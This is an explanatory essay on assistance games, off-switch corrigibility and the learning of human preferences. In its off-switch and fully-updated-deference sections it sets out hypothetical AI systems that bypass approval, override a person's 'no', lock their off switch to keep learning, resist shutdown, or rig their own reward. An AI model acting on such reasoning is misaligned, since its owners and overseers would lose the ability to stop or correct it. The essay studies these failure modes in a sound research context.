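People may also be unable to compare their options. For example, someone might not taste the difference between two recipes with similar amounts of butter. Benavoli and colleagues model this by giving deferral a set of values, one for each recipe she might settle on, with a small penalty for her indecision. If the robot is sure of the recipes' values and they are too close for her to tell apart, it never defers. If it is unsure, its choice depends on whether it judges the set by its lowest or highest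 value. It defers less often when it uses the lowest, even though that sounds more cautious.

#### Why designers can't just add uncertainty

More uncertainty makes a robot more willing to wait, but a robot that knows too little is not much use. Suppose a robot can propose felling one of ten trees, where felling the right one scores 40 points and felling any other loses 30. A robot that has learned which tree is right scores 40. An ignorant robot picks at random, so even a faultless owner has to stop it nine times out of ten, and it averages only 4 points. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most valuable when it was exactly as unsure as its evidence justified. Making it less sure reduced its value more when it had more options.

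### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The robot may have noticed that the tree is rotten and could fall on the house. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases like this, where the person is perfectly rational but doesn't know everything the robot knows.

In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs. The assistant doesn't know this, but it knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

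| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her approval. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 point on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 points on average, so she agrees. This plan averages 1 point over all four combinations. They do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking, which loses at most 1 point, and waits for her approval only when it has version 2.0 code. This plan averages 1.75 points, more than any other. The assistant therefore bypasses her half the time, even though it shares her goals and she makes no mistakes.

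This problem would be solved if the assistant could tell her which code it had. It could then always wait, and they would average 2 points. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait at no loss if the person has all the information it has, and that it never needs to wait if it has all the information she has.

One might expect that giving the person more information would always make the assistant wait more. Garber and colleagues found a counterexample, with three versions of the operating system and two kinds of code:

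| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always wait. She approves the code on version 2.0 and refuses it otherwise, for an average of 1 point. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and wait only with code B. She can then infer from the wait that it has code B, so she knows to refuse it on version 1.0, and the average rises to 1⅓ points. This hint becomes more useful when she knows more about her own system.

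Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also make it wait less. In all these cases the assistant's best plan earns the person more on average than always waiting would, so its behaviour is bad only if we value her control for its own sake or doubt that the payoffs are right. But designers can't assume that a better-informed user will have more control.

### Hearing "no" and carrying on

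Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a robot can learn what someone thinks without leaving the decision to her. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its owner wants the tree gone, and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Before she answers, there is a 4.5% chance (0.05 × 0.9) that she wants to keep the tree and says no, and a 9.5% chance (0.95 × 0.1) that she wants it gone but says no by mistake. If she then says no, the robot still thinks it 68% likely that she wants the tree gone, and felling it is still worth 17.5 points on average.

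If the robot could listen to her answer and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by asking, but it would fell the tree whatever she said. If it had to obey her, it would prefer not to ask. Good's theorem guarantees only that the robot will listen, not that it will obey. A robot that began only 60% sure would leave the tree standing if she said no, because it would then put the value of felling it at −20.

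Neth gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 points to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 points on average, and asking first would be worth 40.5 if her answers were always right, so the assistant asks only if her answer misleads it less than about 1.2% of the time. That leaves little room for the assistant to mishear her or for her to lie, even to herself.

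Good's theorem also assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because evidence can mislead it. A machine that uses ranges of probability instead of exact numbers may also avoid evidence. Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for large problems, and a machine that accounts for the chance that it will update wrongly can have good reason to refuse free evidence.

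Designers could avoid some of these problems by choosing a different decision rule, although Neth notes that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their machines to be too. Misleading answers are harder to avoid, and they also make the outcome depend on the machine's prior, since a robot that starts out 95% sure ignores answers that one starting at 60% would accept. The correct prior may be just as hard to write down as the correct reward, which is the difficulty that led designers to use uncertainty.

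### When disobedience serves people better

A robot that sometimes disobeys can serve a person at least as well as one that always obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's reward from her orders and then does what seems best for her.

Suppose a woman always prefers tea but mistakenly asks her robot for coffee one morning in ten. An obedient robot will bring her the wrong drink on those mornings, while a robot that learns from her orders will soon bring tea every morning. Milli and colleagues proved that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model does at least as well as an obedient one in every round and eventually does better. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. It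 has the most to gain from disobeying people who make many mistakes, but it also takes longest to learn what they want.

But suppose she really does want coffee after a bad night's sleep, and the robot's model doesn't include sleep. The robot will bring her tea on the mornings when she wants coffee, while an obedient robot would be right every day. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first, but eventually did as well as robots with the correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

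A robot can also reject a sensible order because its model rules that order out. If a robot assumes that every pinch of salt changes the value of a soup by the same amount, the best soup has either no salt or as much as possible. No value of θ makes a little salt the best choice, so the robot will never follow an order to add a little.

How the robot estimates θ also affects how much it obeys. In theory, the best robot acts on the average of its posterior, but its prior may outweigh a person's first order, and assuming the wrong β may change what it does. A robot that instead uses the θ that makes the person's orders most probable is worse in theory but may be safer, because it avoids both problems. A wrong β only rescales its estimate, and the robot follows a first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice, provided the designers set a generous limit on the size of θ.

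This also gives the robot a way to test its model. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had seen. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying permanently. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

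### When the robot's own model is wrong

The test doesn't catch every error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When people order the good action, the robot records the order under a label that covers both actions, so it predicts their orders perfectly and passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never do it.

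His main example is a programming mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 point to a person or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It prefers the risky action whatever its estimate of θ, so no order can change its choice. The person loses 50 points in the half of these cases where θ is 1. Even if she earned the maximum of 2 points in the other 95% of cases, her average would still be negative.

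An off switch doesn't help her if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better for her. The gardener would fail in a similar way if its programmers dropped the minus sign from −30. It would believe that felling the tree was good for her in either case, so it would regard any attempt to stop it as a mistake. The same would happen if its prior gave no probability to her loving the tree.

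The theorem about waiting doesn't apply to these robots because it assumes that their probabilities are correct. Carey argues that an off switch should work when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the programmers having avoided serious errors elsewhere.

Suppose they instead program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The person can then order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one, order it to stop. She gets 1 point if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where she can't press the switch, it will take that route, because it expects her to sometimes press the switch by mistake.

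### Fully updated deference

Even a robot without programming errors may eventually stop deferring. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains the approach by imagining that you have written your reward function on a piece of paper, sealed it in an envelope and told an AI to maximise that function. If the AI guesses that the function rewards making paperclips, you can stop it by saying that it guessed wrong. But once it works out what the function is, it no longer needs your corrections.

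The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built an objection on this, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. Suppose an AI considers three reward functions, A, B and C, and starts by pursuing A. Its programmers walk towards the off switch. The AI infers that A is wrong, and that B and C are equally likely. Suppose that it would earn 100 points by pursuing the right reward and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, while its programmers, who know which is right, would earn 70 without its help. If it can either choose an objective now or shut down, its options are:

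| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with A | 0 |
| Switch to B, or to C | 50 |
| Pursue a compromise between B and C | 55 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right one | 70 |

The AI would shut down. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument depends on the AI being better than people at pursuing a given reward. Yudkowsky adds another option: the AI could prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which reward is right, and then pursue that reward. If studying people lowers the total by 5 points, this plan is worth 95, so the AI resists shutdown.

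The gardener could reason in the same way. Suppose it can lock its off switch and read its owner's old letters to find out for certain whether she loves the tree, but loses 1 point by doing so. This plan is worth 23 points, while waiting for her decision is worth 24 − 36e. If her error rate e is above about 3%, the robot will lock the switch and read the letters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

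The AI can resist being switched off before it finishes learning, because it only has to foresee that it could learn more and use what it learned. For the same reason, it may resist attempts to correct its prior if a different prior would lead it to a reward that is wrong according to its current prior.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the reward from human behaviour. But pressing an off switch is human behaviour too, so the AI would then have no reason to treat it as a sign that something was wrong.

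#### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a machine needs no correction once it has learned the right reward. If felling the tree really is worth 40 points to the owner, stopping the robot is a mistake that loses her 40 points, and a robot that prevents that mistake serves her well.

This is true, but it assumes that learning leads to the right reward. The machine that watched a woman choose crisps over fruit became almost certain that she preferred crisps, because its model did not account for temptation. If she tried to stop it from buying more, it would conclude that she had made a mistake. The machine cannot tell whether its confidence is justified, and those who raise the objection want an off switch that works when it is not.

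A second reply is that people who shut an AI down could fix it and restart it, rather than manage without AI. If the AI in the example expected this to earn 97 points, it would prefer shutdown to the 95 it could get by resisting. But it would have to trust its programmers to build a better version, and accept that their changes would improve its reward rather than spoil it.

A third reply is that the machine will never be certain, because behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. But as with the apple and the pear, uncertainty that the machine can't reduce gives it no reason to wait. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, who works with the approach, accepts this but doesn't find the objection from fully updated deference "very compelling".

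The third reply is stronger when the machine meets new situations. A woman's past orders at a café couldn't show whether she preferred curry or soup, but her reaction to a new lunch could. A machine that keeps making new plans may therefore keep learning from people's reactions. This gives it a reason to ask them, but no reason to let them stop it if it could get the same information another way and then ignore their decision.

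Much of the disagreement comes down to which of these premises people reject:

| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| With enough evidence, the machine will learn the right reward | Critics, because its prior or its behavioural model may be wrong |
| The machine can learn what it needs without leaving people in control | Some supporters, because people's reactions to new plans may be irreplaceable evidence |
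| A machine should let people switch it off even when it is right about what they want | Other supporters, because people would be worse off |

On this view, the real weakness is misspecification. A fully updated machine would be safe to leave running if its model were good enough, but with a bad model, uncertainty protects people only while the machine is still learning. People still have to get the model right, though this temporary protection may help a great deal if learning takes years and they use the time to improve the model.

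### Giving deference its own place in the objective

Designers could instead reward the machine for letting people stop it. Carey shows that simple versions of this idea fail. If the reward for shutting down is large, even a working robot will shut down at once and do nothing useful.

Another version, *utility indifference*, gives the robot the same reward for being switched off as it would have expected from carrying on. It then has no reason to resist being switched off. But it also has no reason to preserve the switch, so the design's safety can depend on a tiny difference in reward. In one of Carey's examples, the robot avoids the switch because it can put the switch's parts to some other use. If avoiding the switch loses it slightly more reward than it gains, it lets people stop it.

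Aran Nayebi proposed a more elaborate design in 2025. It gives the machine five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. Their weights differ so much that no gain on a lower-weighted score can make up for a loss on a higher-weighted one. Deference has the largest weight, so the machine lets people stop it however sure it is about what they want. Nayebi proved that such a machine is corrigible in the game of Garber and colleagues, and that small errors in learning the scores lead to only a limited risk of violations over many steps.

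The machine also defers when people are wrong. A gardener that is 95% sure about the tree, with an owner who errs 10% of the time, earns about 34 points by waiting and 36.5 by acting, so the owner loses about 2.5 points on average when it defers. In the file-deletion example, an assistant that always waits earns 1 point instead of 1.75. These losses seem small next to the harm that a machine with a wrong model could do, but they would add up over many decisions, and in an emergency even a short wait could be harmful.

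Such a machine also needs rules about whom to obey. Without them, it would stop as readily for a toddler or a thief as for its owner. The designers must also define deference correctly, since a sign error in the deference score would be at least as dangerous as one in the task score. Defining deference is probably easier than describing everything a person wants, but Nayebi also proved that no general method can determine whether a machine that an attacker has altered will ever stop deferring.

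## Do people have a reward function to be found?

In an assistance game, the machine assigns probabilities to the reward functions a person might have, and it assumes that one of them is hers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so evidence that lowers one candidate's probability raises those of the others. If she has no reward function, the machine will still settle on whichever candidate best fits her behavior.

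Everyone has a reward function in a trivial sense, because some function fits any behaviour, including the smoker's. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even an "agent" that does nothing maximises something. But the assistance game needs a scale of value that exists before the person chooses, covers every outcome she might face and stays the same while the machine learns it.

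### When preferences fit on one scale

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent someone's preferences. Their theorem has four conditions, which apply to gambles as well as to certain outcomes:

- *Completeness*: she can rank any two options, or she finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
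- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each comes with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

Someone who meets all four conditions always chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some function. If we set the value of coffee at 1 and water at 0, the value of tea is the probability of coffee that makes a gamble between coffee and water exactly as good to her as a guaranteed cup of tea. If that probability is 60%, tea is worth 0.6. Without completeness, she might be unable to compare the gamble with the tea, and without continuity, there might be no probability that makes them equally good. Independence lets the machine use the same 0.6 when tea is one prize in a larger gamble.

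Assistance games also assume that the value of a whole life is a discounted sum of rewards for separate steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to represent things like keeping a promise. Being at the station at six may matter to someone only because she promised yesterday to be there, so the description of today's state has to include that promise.

### Values made up when someone asks

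The best-known evidence against a pre-existing scale is an experiment with social security numbers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

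Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with only a range of acceptable prices. For example, a student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine. If the first question is whether she would pay $25, a price taken from the last two digits of her social security number, she has to decide somehow, and she remembers her answer. If she said yes, she will also pay at least $25 for a better wine. Her later choices are consistent with one another because they are all consistent with the first. A machine that learned from her choices would find a reward function that fitted her well, but it would have found a different one if her number had ended in other digits.

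The lack of a prior preference is a worse problem for value learning than an ordinary bias. If a woman wants fruit but gives in to crisps, a machine with the right model of temptation can work out what she wants. But if a student had no particular value for a wine before being asked about it, even a perfect model of her mistakes won't help the machine find one.

The students may not have known the products well. To test whether this mattered, Ariely and colleagues played a 30-second screech to 132 people and then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear more of it. Although everyone had just heard the sound they were pricing, those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40.

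Later studies found effects of different sizes. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies and report that effects were strong in the early ones but weaker and less consistent in later ones. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one apparent failure to replicate the original was misread and that its results matched the original entirely. The keyboard figures come from groups of about 11 students, so a threefold difference in price is probably not typical.

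The way a question is asked can also change which option someone prefers. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Ariely and colleagues describe a similar reversal with two politicians. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged them separately rated the first more highly, while people who compared them side by side preferred the second.

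A machine that learned from separate ratings would therefore learn the opposite of one that learned from comparisons, and more data would make both more confident. There is some reason to trust the comparison here, because 1,000 jobs is hard to judge without another number beside it. But trusting it is a normative assumption that doesn't come from the answers themselves.

### Options that a person can't rank

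Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. If the two were exactly equal to her, an extra £10 a month in either country would make her prefer that one. If it doesn't, the two aren't equal to her, and her preferences don't rank them.

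The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that such gaps are part of the structure of values like liberty and equality, which have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) concludes that if Berlin was right, no utility function can represent human values completely. On this view, there are no correct weights for a machine to find.

One argument for completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences are easy to exploit. Suppose a woman can't rank her job in Leeds against one in Lisbon. She swaps Leeds for Lisbon, then swaps Lisbon for the Leeds job at £1,000 less. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has lost £1,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen's reply that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would have to remember her past choices, much as the wine buyer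 did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers don't consider completeness a requirement of rationality, although most decision theorists think it should be possible to fill in the gaps without contradiction.

A person whom a machine forces to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently each time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

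For example, let A and B be the two jobs, and let A+ be job A with a raise worth 1 point. She can't compare B with A or A+, so she picks at random. Between A+ and A, she chooses A+ 73% of the time, as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts. No three reward values fit these choices exactly, because A and A+ would both have to equal B while differing by 1. If the machine sees each comparison equally often, its best fit puts B halfway between A and A+ and reduces the value of the raise to about 0.63 points. So it mistakes a hard choice for a near-tie and underestimates her preference for the raise.

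Benavoli and colleagues instead describe people with a *choice function*, which takes a set of options and returns all those the person doesn't reject. From A, A+ and B, it would return A+ and B. One way to build such a function is to give each option several scores, perhaps one for freedom and one for security, and reject an option only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

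Spizzirri objects that the machine still has to act. It must weigh the scores against each other after all, pick arbitrarily or ask the person, and asking her about every decision isn't practical. But a machine that can distinguish a gap from a tie can at least identify which decisions to ask about. If most gaps concern large, rare decisions such as emigrating, it wouldn't have to ask very often.

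### Preferences that change

The assistance game also assumes that θ stays fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) replace the fixed θ with a sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …, in which each value can depend on what the machine has just done.

In their main example, a machine can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes it, so the first item is worth −100 points to him. But seeing it makes him a believer, and each further item is then worth 100 points to him. If the machine stops, his original preferences return. We can assume that showing him nothing is worth 0.

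Over ten steps, a machine that scores each step by what Bob wants at the time gets −100 + 9 × 100, or 800 points, by converting him. Conversion pays off from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others:

| Whose judgement counts | What happens if Bob starts as a sceptic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The machine converts him | It gains by making people easier to please |
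| Bob's at the end | It converts him, even if there is only one step | His original objections count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | It leaves him alone | If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one |
| Bob's as he would have been without the machine | It leaves him alone | It can't help him to improve on that |
| Bob's at each moment, but the machine may not change him | It leaves him alone | It may be able to do very little |
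| Bob's at each moment, but the machine looks only one step ahead | It leaves him alone | Some manipulation, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| That of whichever Bob the designers consider right | It depends on their choice | They have to choose |
| Every possible Bob's, and none may end up worse off than without the machine | It leaves him alone | Often the only safe option is to do nothing |

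None of the eight is satisfactory in general. Better inference wouldn't help, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows exactly what each version of Bob wants. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If the conspiracy content were piano lessons that Bob hated at first and came to love, most of us would want the machine to influence him. The rewards therefore leave out something we use to judge the two cases. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if the only test is whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied, a system that respects people looks the same as one that shapes what they want.

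### Machines that steer what they learn

If θ is fixed before the machine acts and the machine updates by Bayes' rule, its expected posterior equals its prior whatever it does. This protects against one kind of manipulation, because the machine can't expect to push its own beliefs towards a reward that is easier to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies how machines lose this protection when they learn a reward and pursue it at the same time.

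In their example, a child will adopt whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. What can go wrong depends on what the child already believes:

| The child's belief | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Name for the learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | None, because the right career is already a fact about the world | *Uninfluenceable* |
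| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | It may change the career, but not the chance of each career | *Unriggable* but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It determines the career | *Riggable* |

In the third case, the child asks its mother even if asking her scores a point less than asking its father by either career's standard. It does this because 9 points as a banker is still more than 1 as a doctor.

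A riggable learner may also avoid learning. Suppose the child knows that both parents would say doctor. Until it asks, it gives each career a weight of one half, so going straight into banking seems to be worth 5 points. Once it asks, it can get at most 1 point. In a simulated version with a small penalty for each step, the learner valued going into banking without asking at 4.9 points, but the plan's true value was −0.1.

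Being unriggable is not enough either. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss. It normally gets a point for winning, but before the toss it can choose to get the point for losing instead. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a win by white is one half, so the process is unriggable. The program chooses to be rewarded for losing because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

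To prevent rigging, Armstrong and colleagues propose that the machine maximise the reward people would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on, since nothing the machine does can change what they would have written. But designers would have to define this hypothetical precisely in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who also wants people to be able to correct the machine.

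### Several people, one θ

Suppose three flatmates share a robot. Two like the window open, which is worth 1 point to each. The third has hay fever, and an open window is worth −5 points to her. If the robot pools their answers as though they came from one person, it sees "open" two times out of three. With β = 1, it infers someone who prefers the window open by about 0.69 points and makes a lot of mistakes. The robot treats the flatmates' disagreement as noise and opens the window.

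Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that learning one reward from many people's comparisons amounts to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in people's rankings. This rule does not account for how much an outcome matters to each person.

Adding up the flatmates' rewards gives 1 + 1 − 5, or −3, so the robot would close the window. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding. If the people and the machine all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and share the same beliefs about the facts, and the machine prefers whatever all the people prefer, then its reward must be a weighted sum of theirs.

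Neither the theorem nor people's behaviour determines the weights. If we divide all of the third flatmate's rewards by five and multiply her β by five, she will make the same choices, but the total becomes 1 + 1 − 1, or +1, and the window opens. Setting β to 1 for everyone doesn't solve this, because it gives more weight to people who choose more carefully. Harsanyi favoured equal weights, arguing that someone who didn't know which of these people she would be should consider each equally likely. But equal weights mean little until we know how to compare one person's points with another's.

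### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these problems all arise because researchers treat preferences as basic, when people construct them from values and reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. Someone choosing a flat first judges each one's rent, light and location separately. She then weighs these against each other as far as she can, perhaps leaving some flats unranked. Finally, she acts on the result. Her choice is evidence of her values, but it doesn't show how she reached it, so it is a poor guide to what she would want from a very different set of flats.

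They therefore propose that designers aim for standards that suit a system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. It wouldn't assume it knew what its user wanted. It would help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people for her.

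This avoids several of the earlier problems. The designers can say that an assistant shouldn't turn its user into a conspiracy theorist without deciding which Bob is right. For systems that affect many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate the standards. For instance, a majority might enjoy an AI that wrote stories using copyrighted work, but the standards could give the copyright holders a veto.

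The proposal no longer has a single quantity to maximise, so it has no formula for choosing between conflicting norms. Spizzirri complains that an instruction to be helpful and harmless only states a conflict and leaves the system to resolve it. People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people *would* agree on, but a machine would have to infer these, and they are no easier to observe than a reward. The machine would also still need to learn what each user wants, so many of the methods for inferring preferences would remain, with norms governing how it uses the results.

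### How Russell answers

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses "preferences" to mean much more than what people will pay for a keyboard. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a complete future life they might lead, and saying which they prefer. On this view, anchoring shows that people are bad at putting prices on things, but they may still have real preferences between lives. Nobody can watch such films, though, so a machine would have to infer how a person ranks whole lives from her choices about things like keyboards and wine. The thought experiment also assumes completeness, since the viewer must either prefer one life or be indifferent.

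Russell accepts that people can be unsure of their own preferences. Someone who has never tried durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, may not know whether she would like it. A true θ could still exist, and the person and the machine would both be learning about it. This explanation is convincing for durian but less so for the screech, because people had already heard it and the first price they were asked about still affected their answers.

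Russell suggests learning what people think about the ways their preferences might change. Bob might be happy for good evidence to change his mind but object to a stream of videos doing it. This would help separate conspiracy content from piano lessons. However, a converted Bob might approve of how he was converted, so the designers would still have to decide whether to ask Bob before or after his conversion. Russell is one of Carroll's co-authors, and they acknowledge in their paper that their model can't express such preferences directly.

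When people disagree, Russell wants the machine to model each person's preferences separately rather than look for one ideal set. That would keep the robot from treating three flatmates as one person with inconsistent preferences. But learning can then no longer settle what the robot should do, because someone still has to decide how much each flatmate counts.

### A useful summary

A more modest defence is that θ can be useful even if it doesn't exist in anyone's head. A commuter may have no fixed exchange rate between minutes and pounds, but a navigation system that assumes one can still give her good directions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to compare everything on a single scale. They also note that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's preferences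 would be impossibly long, and it would be little help in situations that weren't on it.

Under the modest view, some of the theory's main promises no longer hold. The machine has no "right purpose" to converge to, only a summary that fits well or badly. Regret is harder to define without a true reward to measure it against. A summary that works for commuting may also fail for an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life, because more of her choices will be hard and the assistant will have more time to change what she wants.

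It also weakens the argument that uncertainty makes a machine defer. The robot gardener waits for its owner because her decision will reveal what the tree is worth to her. If she makes up her mind only when the robot asks, her answer may depend partly on how it asks, and a robot trained to win her approval could learn to ask in whatever way gets her to agree.

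## Can such machines be built, and do today's assistants work this way?

A machine that plans around θ has to consider many possible rewards and work out, for each one, how the person would respond to whatever the machine does. This takes a lot of computation, whether θ is a fact about the person or only a useful summary, and for years researchers could do it only in toy problems. The companies that train language models also infer a hidden reward from people's choices, but they usually discard the uncertainty about it.

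### Cooking without knowing the recipe

Malik and colleagues tested their faster method on a task in which a person and a robot make a meal together. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one ingredient or do nothing, and they score a point if they end up with the meal the person wants.

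The older method searches through every table of actions she might follow. Since she knows θ, the new one can take a candidate plan for the robot and work out her best action for each recipe directly. The value of a robot plan σ in state s, where s includes θ, is

V(s; σ) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) V(s′; σ′)

The maximum is over her actions aᴴ, the sum is over next states s′, aᴿ is the first action in the plan, and σ′ is what the robot does after seeing aᴴ. The result is still exactly optimal, and with two ingredients it saved a lot of time:

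| Possible recipes | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

If the planner replaces the maximum with an average weighted by the Boltzmann formula, it can also allow for her mistakes.

In some solutions, the person teaches the robot in ways that look odd. The robot starts with meat, which both soup and a sandwich need. The person then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, because preparing bread would leave the robot unsure. A robot that expected her to act as if she were alone made the wrong meal up to half the time. But the advantage depended on her teaching. In tests with simulated people, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when she taught, about 70% when she was rational but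 didn't teach, and about 40% when she was neither rational nor teaching.

Six recipes is still a tiny number. Other early work on assistance games also handled about ten goals or fewer, in small grid worlds.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues took on a much bigger problem in their version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person has the plan of a house, and an assistant helps to build it without seeing the plan. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten types of block, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, although most actions are impossible at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block earns a point if it brings the house closer to the plan and loses a point if it doesn't. The plans came from houses that people had built in an earlier study, and the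 tests used houses left out of training.

If the assistant gives probability p to a block being right, the expected value of placing it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. So it should place the block only if it is more than 50% sure, and at the start it almost never is.

This is a bad situation for *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant places is wrong, so it learns to place none. The reward is also noisy because it depends partly on what the person does. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

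#### Predicting the house, then planning

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The AssistanceZero network takes in everything that has happened so far and makes four predictions:

- which action the search would choose
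- how much reward is still to come
- which type of block belongs at each position
- what the person will do next.

The third prediction is a compressed form of the machine's posterior over θ. No computer could store 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities, but it can store 11,000, ten for each of the 1,100 positions. Some information is lost. For example, if the house is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the network can record a 50% chance of brick for every wall block, but not that the blocks will match. It makes up for much of this loss by predicting again after every action, so after the person places one brick, it can change its prediction for all the walls.

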